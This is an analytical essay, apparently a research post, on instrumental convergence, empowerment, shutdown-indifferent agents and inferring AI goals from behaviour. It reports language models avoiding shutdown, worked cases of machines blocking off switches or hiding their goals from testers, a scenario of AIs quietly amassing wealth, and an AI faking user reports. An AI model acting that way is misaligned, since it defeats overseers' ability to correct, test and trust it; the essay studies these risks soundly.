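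JenniferRM, another participant, asked what such an AI would do if she decided to die after 500 years of climbing mountains and proving theorems. Cannell replied that an AI devoted only to her empowerment would never want her to give up, although by then she might be too powerful for its wishes to matter. He later argued that any properly designed AI would prevent suicide. He gave the example of a happy man who becomes suicidal because of a brain tumour, and who would have said, while still healthy, that he wanted such a tumour treated. One reader objected that euthanasia is legal in several countries and sometimes the right choice. Another pointed out that people deliberately give up options for a while, such as when they go down in a submarine or have themselves tied to a tree in protest.

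Another objection is that the definition of empowerment counts the futures a person can cause, even if they can't tell which action leads to which future. Imagine that an AI puts someone in front of a box that encrypts whatever they do and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. Similarly, someone with 1,024 buttons that each lead to a different future has 10 bits of empowerment, even if the buttons have no labels and they can't choose the future they want. Cannell partly answers this in his post. He notes that some sequence of keystrokes would give any of us billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, so a sensible measure should count only actions that the agent could work out. That would exclude the box, but it requires a model of how the person thinks, and nobody in the thread gives a formula for it.

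### Helpers that block the way

Cannell cites experiments in which agents helped others without knowing their goals. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021), a "leader" tries to get an apple on a small grid while a helper earns reward for the leader's choice, roughly the number of cells the leader can reach in n steps. One of the paper's measures of choice equals empowerment if the world is deterministic and the leader's actual behaviour replaces the maximum in empowerment's definition. Franzmeyer et al. tried n = 1, 3 and 12 and gave the helper a discount factor of 0.1 or 0.7.

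In one layout, the leader could reach the apple only while the helper stood on a switch that held a door open. With longer horizons and the higher discount factor, the helper went to the switch and stayed there. With short horizons and the lower discount factor, the helper did nothing useful, and the leader could not reach the apple.

In the other layout, the door was always open and the apple lay at the end of a dead end. With the higher discount factor, a helper with a short horizon stood in the entrance and kept the leader out, because the leader would have had fewer cells to move to inside. At the same discount factor, a helper with a long horizon moved to a distant cell and let the leader pass, presumably because blocking the dead end would now have reduced the number of places the leader could go.

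The helper that blocked the way gave weight to the leader's choice at later steps, but at each of those steps it counted only what the leader could do next. So an agent can discount the future very little and still do harm if its measure of options covers only a few steps ahead.

Franzmeyer and colleagues also ran two harder games. In one, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it, and the helper did about as well as one that received the leader's own reward. In the other, three helpers protected a leader from pursuers better than helpers with the leader's reward did, perhaps because they got feedback at every step and not only when the leader was caught. To save computing time, the researchers measured how much choice the leader had only one step ahead in both games. The results show that choice can be a useful substitute for a goal, but they aren't evidence that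 it becomes a better one as the horizon gets longer. All the leaders also had goals that were easier to reach with more room to move.

### The lander that wouldn't land

*AvE: Assistance via Empowerment* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) compared helping a person by maximising their empowerment with helping by guessing their goal. In the hardest case, a simulated person was in the centre of a grid with a heavy block on each side, and a helper could move the blocks. A helper that knew the goal was one of two cells succeeded in all 100 trials, and the person needed 2.6 steps on average. When it had to consider every cell, it succeeded in only 50% of trials, because it sometimes put a block on the goal. A helper that maximised the person's empowerment always succeeded without any information about the goal, but the person took 4.8 steps on average.

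In a second experiment, 20 people played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. A program could override their controls but didn't have the flags' location. People landed successfully 17% of the time with an ordinary program and 33% with one that also received a small bonus for empowerment. To save time, the program estimated empowerment from how widely the craft's final positions varied across ten random simulations.

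When Du and colleagues made the bonus too large, the program overrode the player and hovered, since a craft in the air has more places to go than one on the ground. This showed the hoarding problem happening in a running program. Cannell replied that the game is too short to test his claim, and that a craft with limited fuel and years of work to do after landing would have to land to keep its options open. That's plausible for such a mission, but nothing follows the landing in the game, so looking further ahead would give the program no reason to land.

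A longer horizon didn't always help either. Franzmeyer and colleagues ran AvE on two of their own grid layouts. In one layout, the helper opened the door at a horizon of 3 steps but not at 1 or 12. In the other, it stayed out of the leader's way at 1 step but blocked the leader at 3 and 12. The researchers suspected that AvE's estimate mixed the helper's own options with the leader's.

### Does an ideal agent maximise empowerment?

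Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, try to connect empowerment with AIXI, Hutter's ideal learning agent. They use Self-AIXI, a version that improves its policy by predicting its own actions instead of searching through all possible futures. Their main equation is, in simplified form,

variational empowerment = empowerment − D(π\*, ζ)

where π\* is the optimal policy, ζ is the agent's current mixture of policies, and D measures how far apart they are. D is never negative, and it is zero when the two policies agree. As the agent learns, ζ approaches π\* and D shrinks, so the left side rises. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that an ideal agent maximises empowerment and that it may seek power out of curiosity as well as for later rewards.

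The equation supports a much weaker claim. When D reaches zero, variational empowerment equals empowerment, however small that may be. Reducing D makes the estimate more accurate but doesn't give the agent more options. For example, a clip machine that has learned to enter the clip factory, which it can never leave, may follow the optimal policy perfectly and still have hardly any options.

The result also requires an agent with unlimited time, unlimited computing power and a prior that gives some weight to the true environment. Earlier work on Self-AIXI shows that its expected reward approaches the best possible. Hayashi and Takahashi also assume that its policy approaches π\*, which doesn't follow if several policies are equally good. Their paper includes no experiments and doesn't compare agents with different rewards. Since π\* depends on the rewards, an agent rewarded for clips and one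 rewarded for staples would approach different policies, so the paper doesn't support the claim that different goals lead to one path.

### Empowerment as practice

Keeping options open may still be a good way to prepare an agent for a goal it will receive later. In *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025) trained agents first to maximise empowerment on a grid and then to reach a particular cell. They had the same problem as in the 5-by-5 example: at 32 steps, nearly every cell had the same empowerment. Agents that practised with a horizon of several steps learned their later tasks faster than those with a horizon of one step, but too long a horizon made the practice less useful.

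Their solution is discounted empowerment, which adds up the values for all horizons with shrinking weights:

E₁ + λE₂ + λ²E₃ + …

They set λ to 0.95 and found that its exact value made little difference, and the 5-by-5 grid suggests why. The centre's total is 3.9 bits higher than a corner's at λ = 0.95 and 4.3 bits higher at λ = 1, and the whole difference comes from horizons of seven steps or fewer. An agent with this reward therefore heads for the centre only because of the short horizons in the sum.

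Schneider and colleagues tested two simple learning methods, REINFORCE and actor-critic, on every possible goal cell, with 835 training runs for each method. Practice clearly sped up learning with both. With PPO and DQN, more advanced methods tested on randomly chosen goals, practice made only a minor difference, and PPO showed no clear improvement. So one kind of practice can prepare agents for hundreds of different goals. But each agent in the 835 runs still needed further training to reach its own cell. After that training, agents with goals in opposite corners no longer take the same path.

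## 2024–2026: How much a shared interest in power predicts

An advanced AI knows its goal, unlike an agent that practises keeping its options open before it has one, but someone trying to predict the AI doesn't know that goal. Two philosophers have used decision theory to work out how much such an observer can predict. Both find some truth in instrumental convergence, but less than the arguments about dangerous AI seem to need.

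### Even odds of survival

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow, like Thorstad, distinguishes what would help an agent from what the agent will try to get, and asks only about the second.

Gallow represents an agent's desires by giving each possible world a number, which is higher the more the agent wants that world. An observer who knows nothing about the desires treats the numbers as random draws. Gallow assumes that all worlds have the same average value, that a value is equally likely to fall a given distance above or below the average, and that an observer who learned one world's value would learn nothing about another's.

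Suppose a machine must decide, once, whether to stay on or switch itself off. Switching off leads to one particular world. Staying on leads to one of ten others, each with a probability of 10%, and the machine can't influence which. A randomly chosen goal gives each world a random value, so the choice is between the average of ten random values and a single one. The difference is as likely to be positive as negative, so each option is better for half of all goals. The odds would be the same if staying on led to a thousand possible worlds. Gallow proves this for any two options in a one-off decision, which is why he gives such an agent no better than even odds of protecting its own survival.

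With three options, the odds can differ. Suppose the machine can switch off, carry on as it is, or redesign itself. The first two have certain results, but a redesign leads to one of four equally likely worlds. If the values follow a bell curve, an average of four is less likely to be extreme than a single value, so redesigning is less often the best or the worst option. It is best for 28% of goals, and each of the others is best for 36%. If a redesign could lead to 100 equally likely worlds, it would be best for 25.2%.

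Gallow proves that if each of n options leads to different worlds, each is best for at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of goals. With three options, that minimum is 25%. An option would have a 1/4 chance of beating both rivals if the two comparisons were separate coin tosses, and the chance can't be lower than that, because an option that beats one rival is more likely to beat the other too. The bias against uncertain results is small, but it counts against the 2010 claim, because a machine can rarely foresee what a more intelligent version of itself would do.

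### Choices that lead to more choices

If the machine can choose among the ten worlds after it decides to stay on, Turner's count of end states applies again, and staying on is better for ten goals in eleven, or 91%. Having many possible futures favors staying on only if the machine can choose between them.

Gallow extends this to a long series of prizes. Each day the machine either takes that day's prize, which ends the game, or waits for the next one. With 1,000 prizes and no penalty for waiting, the first prize is the best for only one goal in 1,000, so 99.9% of machines wait on the first day. After 100 days, 90% are still waiting. Two machines with independently drawn goals therefore have an 81% chance of acting identically for the first 100 days, and with 10,000 prizes the chance is 98%. In this example, a longer series of choices lengthens the period in which most machines act alike,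 but the only behavior they share is waiting.

A bias towards more choices isn't a bias towards survival either. In another of Gallow's examples, an agent can stop safely or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death, and it gets the same choice each time it survives. With at most five rounds, there are six plans, and five of them begin with pulling the trigger. If each plan is equally likely to be the best, 83% of agents play, and about a third of all agents die.

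This example depends on goals that attach value to the rounds themselves. If only the result mattered, half of random goals would favour being alive and half being dead. Most machines with plans for later would surely stop at once, but the game leaves out everything that survival would let them do. So the odds depend on both the decision and the goals, and Gallow doesn't claim to know which decisions a superintelligence will face.

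Gallow finds goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. Suppose a machine can either keep its goals and then choose between clips and staples, or change its goals in a way that makes it choose clips. Two of the three possible outcomes involve keeping its goals, so it keeps them for two thirds of random goals. There are exceptions, such as a machine that wants to press a button as often as possible even though each press changes its goal. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals at all. Gallow's result doesn't depend on such a requirement, because he only counts the goals that favour each choice.

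### Three strengths of convergence

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the idea that agents seek power. His agents move through a tree of choices and chance events to one of a finite number of outcomes. Each agent gives every outcome a utility between 0 and 1 and maximises expected utility. He assumes that swapping utilities between outcomes produces an equally likely goal, that no range of goals has a probability of zero, and that agents almost never value all outcomes equally. Unlike Gallow, he doesn't assume that the utilities are independent of each other.

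An instrumental goal such as power ranks the situations an agent could get into. Tarsney calls it weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked of two situations as the lower-ranked one. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked one, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. In each case, this must hold for every distribution of goals that meets his conditions.

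In his model, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of results, including different probabilities of the same outcomes. If one situation offers everything another does and something more, choosing it is strictly convergent. For example, a workshop that can make clips or staples is at least as good for every goal as one that can make only clips, and better for some goals. If the stronger situation also lets the agent improve on the other's results in every direction, convergence is absolute, and the agent will accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to reach that situation.

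Survival fits this pattern if an agent that stays on can always get the same result as being off by doing nothing. In Gallow's model, being on but idle and being off are two different worlds, and a machine may prefer the one in which it is off. Tarsney accepts that an exact match is an idealisation and that real choices nearly always involve giving something up.

He also compares situations that offer different things. Suppose one option gives clips with a probability of 1/2, staples with 1/3 and pins with 1/6. A second lets the machine choose between two lotteries. One gives clips 1/3, staples 1/2 and pins 1/6, and the other gives clips 1/6, staples 2/3 and pins 1/6. The second option offers more choice, but machines take it only if they prefer staples to clips. Either preference is equally likely, so this kind of power is only weakly convergent.

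### Positions that power can't rank

Tarsney proves that no convergent instrumental goal can rank every pair of situations. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and a machine can get into one of two positions. In the first, it can rule out one outcome, leaving the others at a probability of 1/3 each. In the second, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

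| Goal | Expected utility of ruling one out | Expected utility of raising one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

Most agents choose the first position if most are easy to please, and the second if most are hard to please. Tarsney's conditions allow distributions very close to either extreme, so they don't determine which position gives more power. If the utilities are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, each position is better for exactly half of all goals.

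Both kinds of agent would want absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Tarsney therefore expects convergence to predict more about agents that have a good chance of getting close to absolute power. How good the chance must be before an agent tries still depends on its goal. Suppose each of the four outcomes has a probability of 1/4 if the machine does nothing, and a failed attempt to gain absolute power has a utility of 0. The hard-to-please machine tries if its chance of success is above 25%, and the easy-to-please machine only if it is above 75%.

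If many strong agents share the world, none may have a realistic chance of absolute power, and seeking more influence may be risky. A shared interest in power would then predict much less about how they behave. One agent's power also doesn't always come at another's expense. For example, if several friends order a pizza together and each would accept any suggestion, each has absolute power over the toppings.

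### What a longer future adds

The workshop with one possible extension shows when a longer future increases an agent's power. Suppose the plan ends on day T and the machine can always make fewer clips than its maximum. It can finish with any number of clips from 0 to T if it stays small, or from 0 to 2(T−10) if it extends. When T is 15, staying small gives it more options. When T is greater than 20, extending lets it reach every number it could reach by staying small, and more.

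How often a machine extends depends on both T and the kind of goal it has. In the table, "random value for each total" means that a goal might, for instance, favour exactly 57 clips, and that ties are broken by coin toss. In the last column, the goal may also depend on whether the machine built the extension, which is closer to Gallow's model.

| Last day of the plan | More clips are always better | Random value for each total | Random value for each total and route |
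| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 0% extend | 34% extend | 41% extend |
| 20 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30 | 100% | 62% | 57% |
| 100 | 100% | 72% | 64% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 75% | 66% |

The last two columns never rise above 75% and 67%, however late the plan ends. Extending the plan makes the prediction certain only in the column that already assumes more clips always serve the agent's goal. For the other goals, most of the gain comes in the first hundred days.

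### Which goals are likely

As with Turner's theorems, these percentages depend on how one counts goals. Gallow shows that when options lead to different worlds, infinitely many desires make any given option the best, so some distribution over desires makes almost any choice nearly certain. Symmetry conditions exclude such distributions because an ignorant observer has no reason to favour one outcome over another. But an observer's ignorance doesn't make the machine's goal random, and the observer usually knows something about the machine, such as who built it and how they trained it.

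Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, makes this point against Krakovna and Kramar, who treat all reward functions that fit the training data as equally likely. On that assumption, an agent that has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes is no more likely to leave an unattended albino snake alone than to take it. Real systems usually do better because they learn general features such as theft. In his other paper, Thorstad reads Gallow's results as further evidence that arguments that agents will seek power require substantive assumptions about what those agents want.

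Experiments could replace some of these assumptions. Thorstad discusses one by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Three models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the prompt told them to comply, the rates fell to 2%, 0% and 72% respectively. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that the three models they tested stopped avoiding shutdown when given instructions explaining how to shut down. These results come from short tasks, so they are little evidence about long-term plans, but they show that an agent's behaviour can depend heavily on how it understands its task.

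### Machines that don't care how long they run

The philosopher Elliott Thornley wants agents that pursue their goals competently but never resist shutdown. In 2025 he proposed training them to have preferences only between lives of the same length, where a life ends when the agent receives a shutdown signal. A clip-making agent with such preferences would rather make 180 clips than 100 if both lives last 100 days, but it has no preference between a 15-day life and a 100-day life, however many clips it makes in each.

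Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. Lacking a preference differs from ordinary indifference, because an indifferent machine would choose whichever option offered one extra clip, but no number of extra clips makes Thornley's machine prefer one length to another.

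Almost any action leaves some chance of each length. Thornley argues that a competent agent won't give anything up to make one result more likely than another if it has no preference between them, just as someone who likes two flavours of ice cream equally won't bribe the seller to get one of them. He then proves that the agent never gives anything up to change when it is likely to be shut down. The agent chooses one option over another if it is at least as good for every possible length and better for some length, whatever the probabilities of the lengths.

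Suppose a machine that has decided to extend its workshop can spend the equivalent of one clip on blocking its off switch:

| Action | If shutdown comes after 15 days | If shutdown comes after 100 days | Expected clips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave the switch alone | 10 clips (90% likely) | 180 clips (10% likely) | 27 |
| Block the switch | 9 clips (10% likely) | 179 clips (90% likely) | 162 |

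An ordinary paperclip maximiser blocks its off switch, but Thornley's machine leaves the switch alone because blocking it would mean making one fewer paperclip, however long the machine ends up running.

Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, the agent maximises expected utility as if it couldn't affect how long it runs. It can still make long-term investments. If it gives both run lengths equal weight, extending the workshop is worth 95 clips on average and staying small is worth 57.5, so it builds the extension. This agent plans for the distant future and seeks to grow, but it doesn't protect itself from shutdown. It can also take care when crossing a road, because a car accident doesn't count as a shutdown signal.

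The proof doesn't cover every case. For example, a machine might build a factory on top of its off switch simply because that is the best site, though installing several switches in different places would reduce this risk. A more difficult case involves information. Suppose a short life brings 10 clips, and a long one brings 180 if wire is cheap and 20 if it is expensive, with each price equally likely. The machine has a 50% chance of a long life at either price, so a long life brings 100 clips on average.

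Now the machine can give up one clip to build a guard robot that raises its chance of a long life to 90%, but only if wire is cheap. A long life then becomes a sign of cheap wire, and the average for long lives rises to about 122 clips. A machine that gives long and short lives equal weight therefore builds the guard, even though that means resisting shutdown. Thornley acknowledges this problem but expects it to matter little in practice.

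These agents can also be reckless. If stealing wire would get the machine one more clip no matter how long it runs before shutdown, it steals, even if the theft will almost certainly make people shut it down. Thornley replies that people can then retrain the machine to treat theft as something bad. That works for theft, but retraining comes too late if the first mistake is irreversible.

Thorstad's main objection is that agents trained as Thornley proposes perform worse. He describes experiments in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents to collect coins on a grid. In his example, an agent has two steps, or five if it presses a button. An ordinary agent learns to press the button and collect both coins. An agent trained by Thornley's method chooses the length at random, yet it still scores as perfectly useful on the researchers' measure because it does as well as possible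 for whichever length it chose. Thorstad compares this to a tax dodger who reasons that he will be better off not paying whether or not he goes to jail, and ignores that paying makes jail less likely.

Thornley responds to the problem of random choices by arguing that agents in the real world would rarely face options with completely different lengths. The agent would still give up a lot. In the off-switch table, it loses 135 expected clips by leaving the switch alone. This is intended if people should decide how long the agent runs, but it could be a real loss if they were about to shut down a useful machine by mistake.

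### Goals for a week and rules about actions

A reply on LessWrong argues that an agent can maximise expected utility without trying to control the whole future. It responds to people who think that a useful agent must maximise expected utility, since otherwise others could exploit it through a series of bad trades, and that it will therefore seek such control. Expected utility theory doesn't limit what an agent can value. For example, an agent could get one point for making the same trade as a profit-maximising trader when that trade is legal, and one point for not trading when it isn't. Chess programs consider only legal moves on the board, and they still play far better than humans.

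A goal can also cover a fixed period. Suppose a machine gets a new order every Monday and values only the clips it makes by Sunday. Even if it can plan centuries ahead, it never extends its small workshop, because an extension takes ten days. The drawback is that on Sunday evening it would melt down its own tools for one more clip, since next week's production has no value to it yet. A training method called MONA addresses this by adding an overseer's rating of each action to the immediate reward, so that the overseer can take later effects into account.

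Rules about actions, unlike ordinary penalties, hold at any planning horizon. The machine that valued a city at 1,000 clips would still dismantle it under a long enough plan, but a rule never to build on the meadow next door would bind it however long the plan. The machine could still sell the meadow to a builder without breaking the rule. A rule against causing damage would cover that case, but almost every action carries some risk of damage, so the rule has to allow small risks. If it allows any action with a risk below 1%, the machine could take a hundred separate actions with a risk of 0.9% each, which together have a 60% chance of damaging the meadow.

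A machine can also want to keep running but prefer to stop when people ask it to. Thorstad's dog, for example, wants to eat disgusting things it finds on walks but drops them when told. A request to stop can also change how risky the machine thinks it is to continue. Suppose it would gain 180 points by continuing and 10 by stopping, and it values a disaster at −10,000. If the request raises its estimate of the risk of disaster from continuing from 0.01% to 5%, the expected value of continuing falls from about 179 to −329, so the machine stops. This works only if the machine counts the disaster as bad and believes the people asking know something it doesn't.

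None of this shows that developers will choose such goals. Results are often easier to score than actions, so an agent that follows rules may cost more to train. Developers could train one agent without the rules, then train a second to imitate it except where that would break the rules. This could roughly double the cost and would require building the more dangerous agent first. Companies have reasons to pay for it, since an agent that ignores rules could cause expensive trouble for its users, but a race to build superintelligence would make them less willing to pay.

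## 2000–2026: Telling long-horizon agents apart by what they do

Developers need a way to check which goal an agent has ended up with, whether they choose goals that last a week or a century. If patient superintelligences were "behaviorally indistinguishable", as the LessWrong commenter claimed, developers couldn't identify an agent's goal by watching what it does.

An action is evidence about an agent's goal only if it is more likely under one goal than under another. The clip machine and the staple machine both invest for 100 steps before spending, so their actions provide no such evidence until the first purchase. But an observer can learn a machine's goal much earlier by offering it a new choice.

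### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain a given policy or record of actions, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a good policy given a reward function. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) gave three methods for this and described an obstacle they called degeneracy, in which the same policy is optimal for a large set of reward functions.

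A reward of zero for everything always belongs to this set, because it makes every policy optimal. So does a reward function that gives a point for whatever the agent does and nothing for anything else. Ng and Russell suggested picking the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms its alternatives by the widest margin, which excludes the zero reward. But an observer who has only seen the clip machine invest would probably conclude from this method that the machine values investing for its own sake.

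Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much remains unknown for agents that act slightly at random. Such an agent gets a bonus for being unpredictable, with a weight λ, and chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(Q/λ), where Q is the value of taking the action and acting well afterwards. Its mistakes are informative, since an agent that rarely makes a particular mistake must lose a lot by it. Even so, a policy π fits every reward function of the form

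f(s, a) = λ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

where s is the state, a the action, s′ the next state, and v any function that gives each state a number. The policy provides no information about v. With 10 states and 4 actions in each, a reward function consists of 40 numbers. The policy determines only 30, because the four probabilities in each state have to add up to 1, so 10 numbers remain free.

The ambiguity arises because an agent can choose an action for its immediate reward or for the state it leads to. The problem is severe in instrumental convergence because the agent does so much for the sake of something later.

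### Two discount factors or two environments

An observer can separate immediate from later rewards by watching agents that share a goal but have different discount factors. Suppose a machine cares only about two buttons. The left one gives a reward of *a* at once, and the right one gives *b* one step later. With λ = 1 and a discount factor of γ = 0.5, the machine presses left 73% of the time, so a − 0.5b = 1. The values of *a* and *b* could be, for example, 1 and 0, 3.5 and 5, or 51 and 100. A second machine with the same rewards and λ but γ = 0.9 presses left only 27% of the time, so a − 0.9b = −1. Only a = 3.5 and b = 5 satisfy both equations.

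Changing the environment can also reveal the two rewards. If the right button's reward arrives after two steps instead of one, the machine with γ = 0.5 presses left 90% of the time. This gives a − 0.25b = 2.25, which again leads to a = 3.5 and b = 5.

Cao and colleagues prove a general version. If two agents share a reward function but have different discount factors or environments, their policies together can determine the reward function up to a constant. The two agents' problems must be what the paper calls value-distinguishing, which roughly requires that the available actions affect what happens next in sufficiently varied ways. If an agent's actions don't affect its next state, for example, its patience makes no difference to its choices, so observing a more patient agent adds no information.

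Under similar conditions, Cao and colleagues show that an observer can also identify a fixed reward function from a single agent with a deadline, by watching how its policy changes as its time runs out. But the agent must be able to reach every state, because its behaviour contains no information about rewards in states it can never visit.

These results help less than they seem to when agents share a long opening, because they assume that the observer knows the whole policy, including the probability of very rare actions. Suppose the clip machine's randomness has a weight of λ = 10,000 clips. Spending at the first step would yield 1,000 clips instead of 131,500, so the machine does so with a probability of about two in a million. The chance of any early purchase in the first fifty steps is less than one in a thousand. The perfect maximisers in the 2010 claim never make such mistakes.

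The theorem about two discount factors also requires the observer to know both of them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons (2024)* addresses a harder problem, in which several experts share a reward function but have different, unknown discount factors. The algorithms therefore have to learn the discount factors together with the reward.

### When the observer is wrong about patience

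Suppose the machine in the small workshop doesn't build its extension. If it values clips and its discount factor is 0.93, just below the threshold for extending, it should not build. An observer who thinks the discount factor is 0.94 will expect it to build and conclude that it must want something else. The observer might guess that it dislikes building or prefers to do little.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that even the smallest error in the observer's discount factor can have large effects. They measure the distance between two reward functions from 0, when both rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. If the discount factor is wrong by any amount, no bound below 0.5 can be guaranteed for the distance between the inferred reward function and the true one.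 The theorem covers perfect maximisers and the usual models of agents that act slightly at random, in any environment where actions make a difference.

For example, in the hallway with two factories, a second reward function for the staple machine could keep the usual point per step in the staple factory but also subtract 9,900 points for entering and add 100 points at every later step. At γ = 0.99, the added points are worth exactly 9,900 on entry, so the two reward functions lead to the same behaviour. An observer who assumes this discount factor can't tell which one the machine has.

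If the machine's real discount factor is 0.989, the refunds are worth only 8,991. Under the second reward function, the staple door would then be worth about −819, so the machine would go to the clip factory. An error of 0.001 in the discount factor can therefore make an observer accept a reward function that would lead the machine to choose the wrong door. Larger charges and refunds would produce the same mistake with a smaller error.

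This is a worst case, since nobody would guess such an odd system of charges without a reason. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible reward functions may avoid the problem, but the observer then needs to be sure that the true one is still among them. They also prove that the usual models for agents with some randomness tolerate any error about how random the agent is, so some wrong assumptions do less harm than others.

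Agents that don't discount by a constant factor are harder still to tell apart by what they do. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of someone who can buy a gym membership (−1 point), exercise (−16) and then enjoy the benefits (+30). A reward t steps away is divided by 1 + t. Before buying the membership, the person values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it seems worthwhile. After buying it, they value exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

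What the person does depends on how they deal with this conflict. Someone who sticks to the original plan buys the membership and exercises. Someone who makes a new plan at every step buys it and goes home. Someone who foresees the change of mind never buys it. All three have the same goal and the same discounting, but an observer might conclude that the first likes exercise, the second likes paying for memberships, and the third has no interest in fitness. Skalse and Abate prove that when agents discount in any way other than by a constant factor, their behaviour generally doesn't contain enough information to identify the policy that would be best for them, however much of it is observed.

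### A free clip or a free staple

An observer who can intervene can tell the machines apart more simply, by offering each a choice between one free paperclip and one free staple while both are investing. Choosing takes no time, uses no resources and doesn't affect the investments. If W is the value of everything else the machine will do, the clip machine gets 1 + W from taking the clip and W from taking the staple. W cancels out, so it takes the clip at any discount factor above zero and with any planning horizon. The staple machine takes the staple for the same reason.

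One question is therefore enough to distinguish two machines that would otherwise have acted identically for 100 steps. This refutes the claim that such agents are indistinguishable, but not the weaker claim that they would act alike if left to themselves. The test also works for goals nobody thought to compare in advance. A machine that picks one of 1,024 items provides up to ten bits of information about what it values.

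The hard part is making sure that neither free item can be used for growth. Suppose someone would buy the free clip for 1% of the price of a new staple, while the free staple has no buyer. If the staple machine sells the clip and invests the money for 100 steps, it can buy 1.3 staples, so it takes the clip, just as the clip machine does. With 1,000 steps of growth, a resale value of one part in 10²¹ of the price of a staple would be enough to make it choose the clip. The longer a machine expects to invest, the more carefully the tester has to rule out any such value.

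The test also requires the machine to care about a single item. A machine whose goal is to have at least a million clips may not care about one clip if it is already certain to reach its goal, and a happiness machine may have no preference between a clip and a staple. The tester could offer the happiness machine a choice between a clip and a pleasant afternoon for a stranger, but would need some idea of which goals to test for.

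### Agents that know about the test

The choice is no longer free of risk when the agent knows that someone is watching and will act on what it chooses. Suppose the staple machine makes one staple a day from tomorrow onwards, and people want to shut down any machine that isn't a clip machine. Taking the free staple gains it 1 point now but adds a probability p of losing its whole future, which is worth γ/(1−γ). It does better to take the clip if p is greater than (1−γ)/γ.

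| γ | Value of the future, in staples | Added risk of shutdown above which the machine takes the clip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1 | never |
| 0.9 | 9 | 11% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 1% |
| 0.999 | 999 | 0.1% |

The machine that doesn't discount the future and expects to buy 131,500 staples at step 101 takes the clip if the added risk is above one in 131,500. More patient agents are therefore more willing to hide their goals, so the test is least reliable for the agents that the 2010 claim was about.

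The observer learns less when more machines hide their goals. If clip and staple machines are equally common and half of the staple machines pretend to want clips, a machine that takes the clip has a 67% chance of being a clip machine. If all of the staple machines pretend, the chance stays at 50%. A machine that takes the staple still reveals its goal.

Testers can reduce the incentive to pretend by making an honest answer safe, for example by promising not to shut the machine down, though this works only if the machine believes them. They can also try to hide the test among ordinary choices. But a machine that can't tell tests from ordinary choices may behave as if someone were always watching, as long as pretending interferes little with its goals.

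Cannell argued in 2022 that two AIs with long horizons would take similar first steps even if only one of them served people's goals. This argument makes this problem more pressing. A reader replied that an AI that serves people has a reason not to seek power when doing so would cause friction or conflict with them. The two AIs should then differ early on in how they treat people who object. The reader added that deception would make the difference smaller, since an AI with other goals could also act considerately while people are able to stop it.

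The evidence might be something such an AI fails to do. In one scenario from the same discussion, people rely on AI assistants for every important decision, and the economy grows faster and faster. Everything seems to be going well, but there is strangely little progress in extending human life. Nobody catches an AI doing anything wrong, and by the time the lack of progress is obvious, AIs control most of the wealth.

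### Whether training produces distant goals

All this assumes that advanced AI systems will have long-term goals. In 2022 the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued that most useful systems won't need them. They compared a company with a human chief executive and AI engineers to one run entirely by AI, and doubted that the second would have much of an advantage. The world is chaotic, so better reasoning helps a lot with forecasting the next few days or weeks but much less with the distant future, where a simple rule of thumb does about as well. Developers can also grade software or a bridge design soon after an AI produces it, but a ten-year strategy provides very little feedback to train on.

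Barak and Edelman say that an agent has a goal if, in retrospect, pursuing it is the simplest explanation of what the agent did. This definition is sensible for a finished game of chess but creates a difficulty for the machines that invest first. After 100 steps, the simplest explanation of the clip machine's behaviour is that it wants money. But if it can already choose clips over staples in a costless test, it seems more natural to say that clips were its goal all along.

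Vanessa Kosoy, an AI researcher, objected to the argument from chaos. Unpredictable details average out in systems that keep returning to the same range of states, but wealth and technology have grown for a long time without settling into such a range. An agent can also see that more resources would probably be useful over the next century without forecasting that century's economy. So chaos is a stronger argument against elaborate long-term plans than against simple ones such as "invest".

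Christiano agreed with Barak and Edelman that AI might have its main advantage in short, well-defined tasks, and that deliberately building narrow systems could postpone the danger. But he thought that training on short tasks could still produce long-term goals. In *Mechanism 1*, he imagines a company that rewards an AI for code that performs well in the first hour after release. This also rewards code that hides errors or fakes user reports. When the company discovers the tampering weeks later, it trains the AI not to do it. The AI may learn not to tamper at all, or only to avoid tampering that people will eventually notice. In the second case, the company has unintentionally extended the AI's planning horizon.

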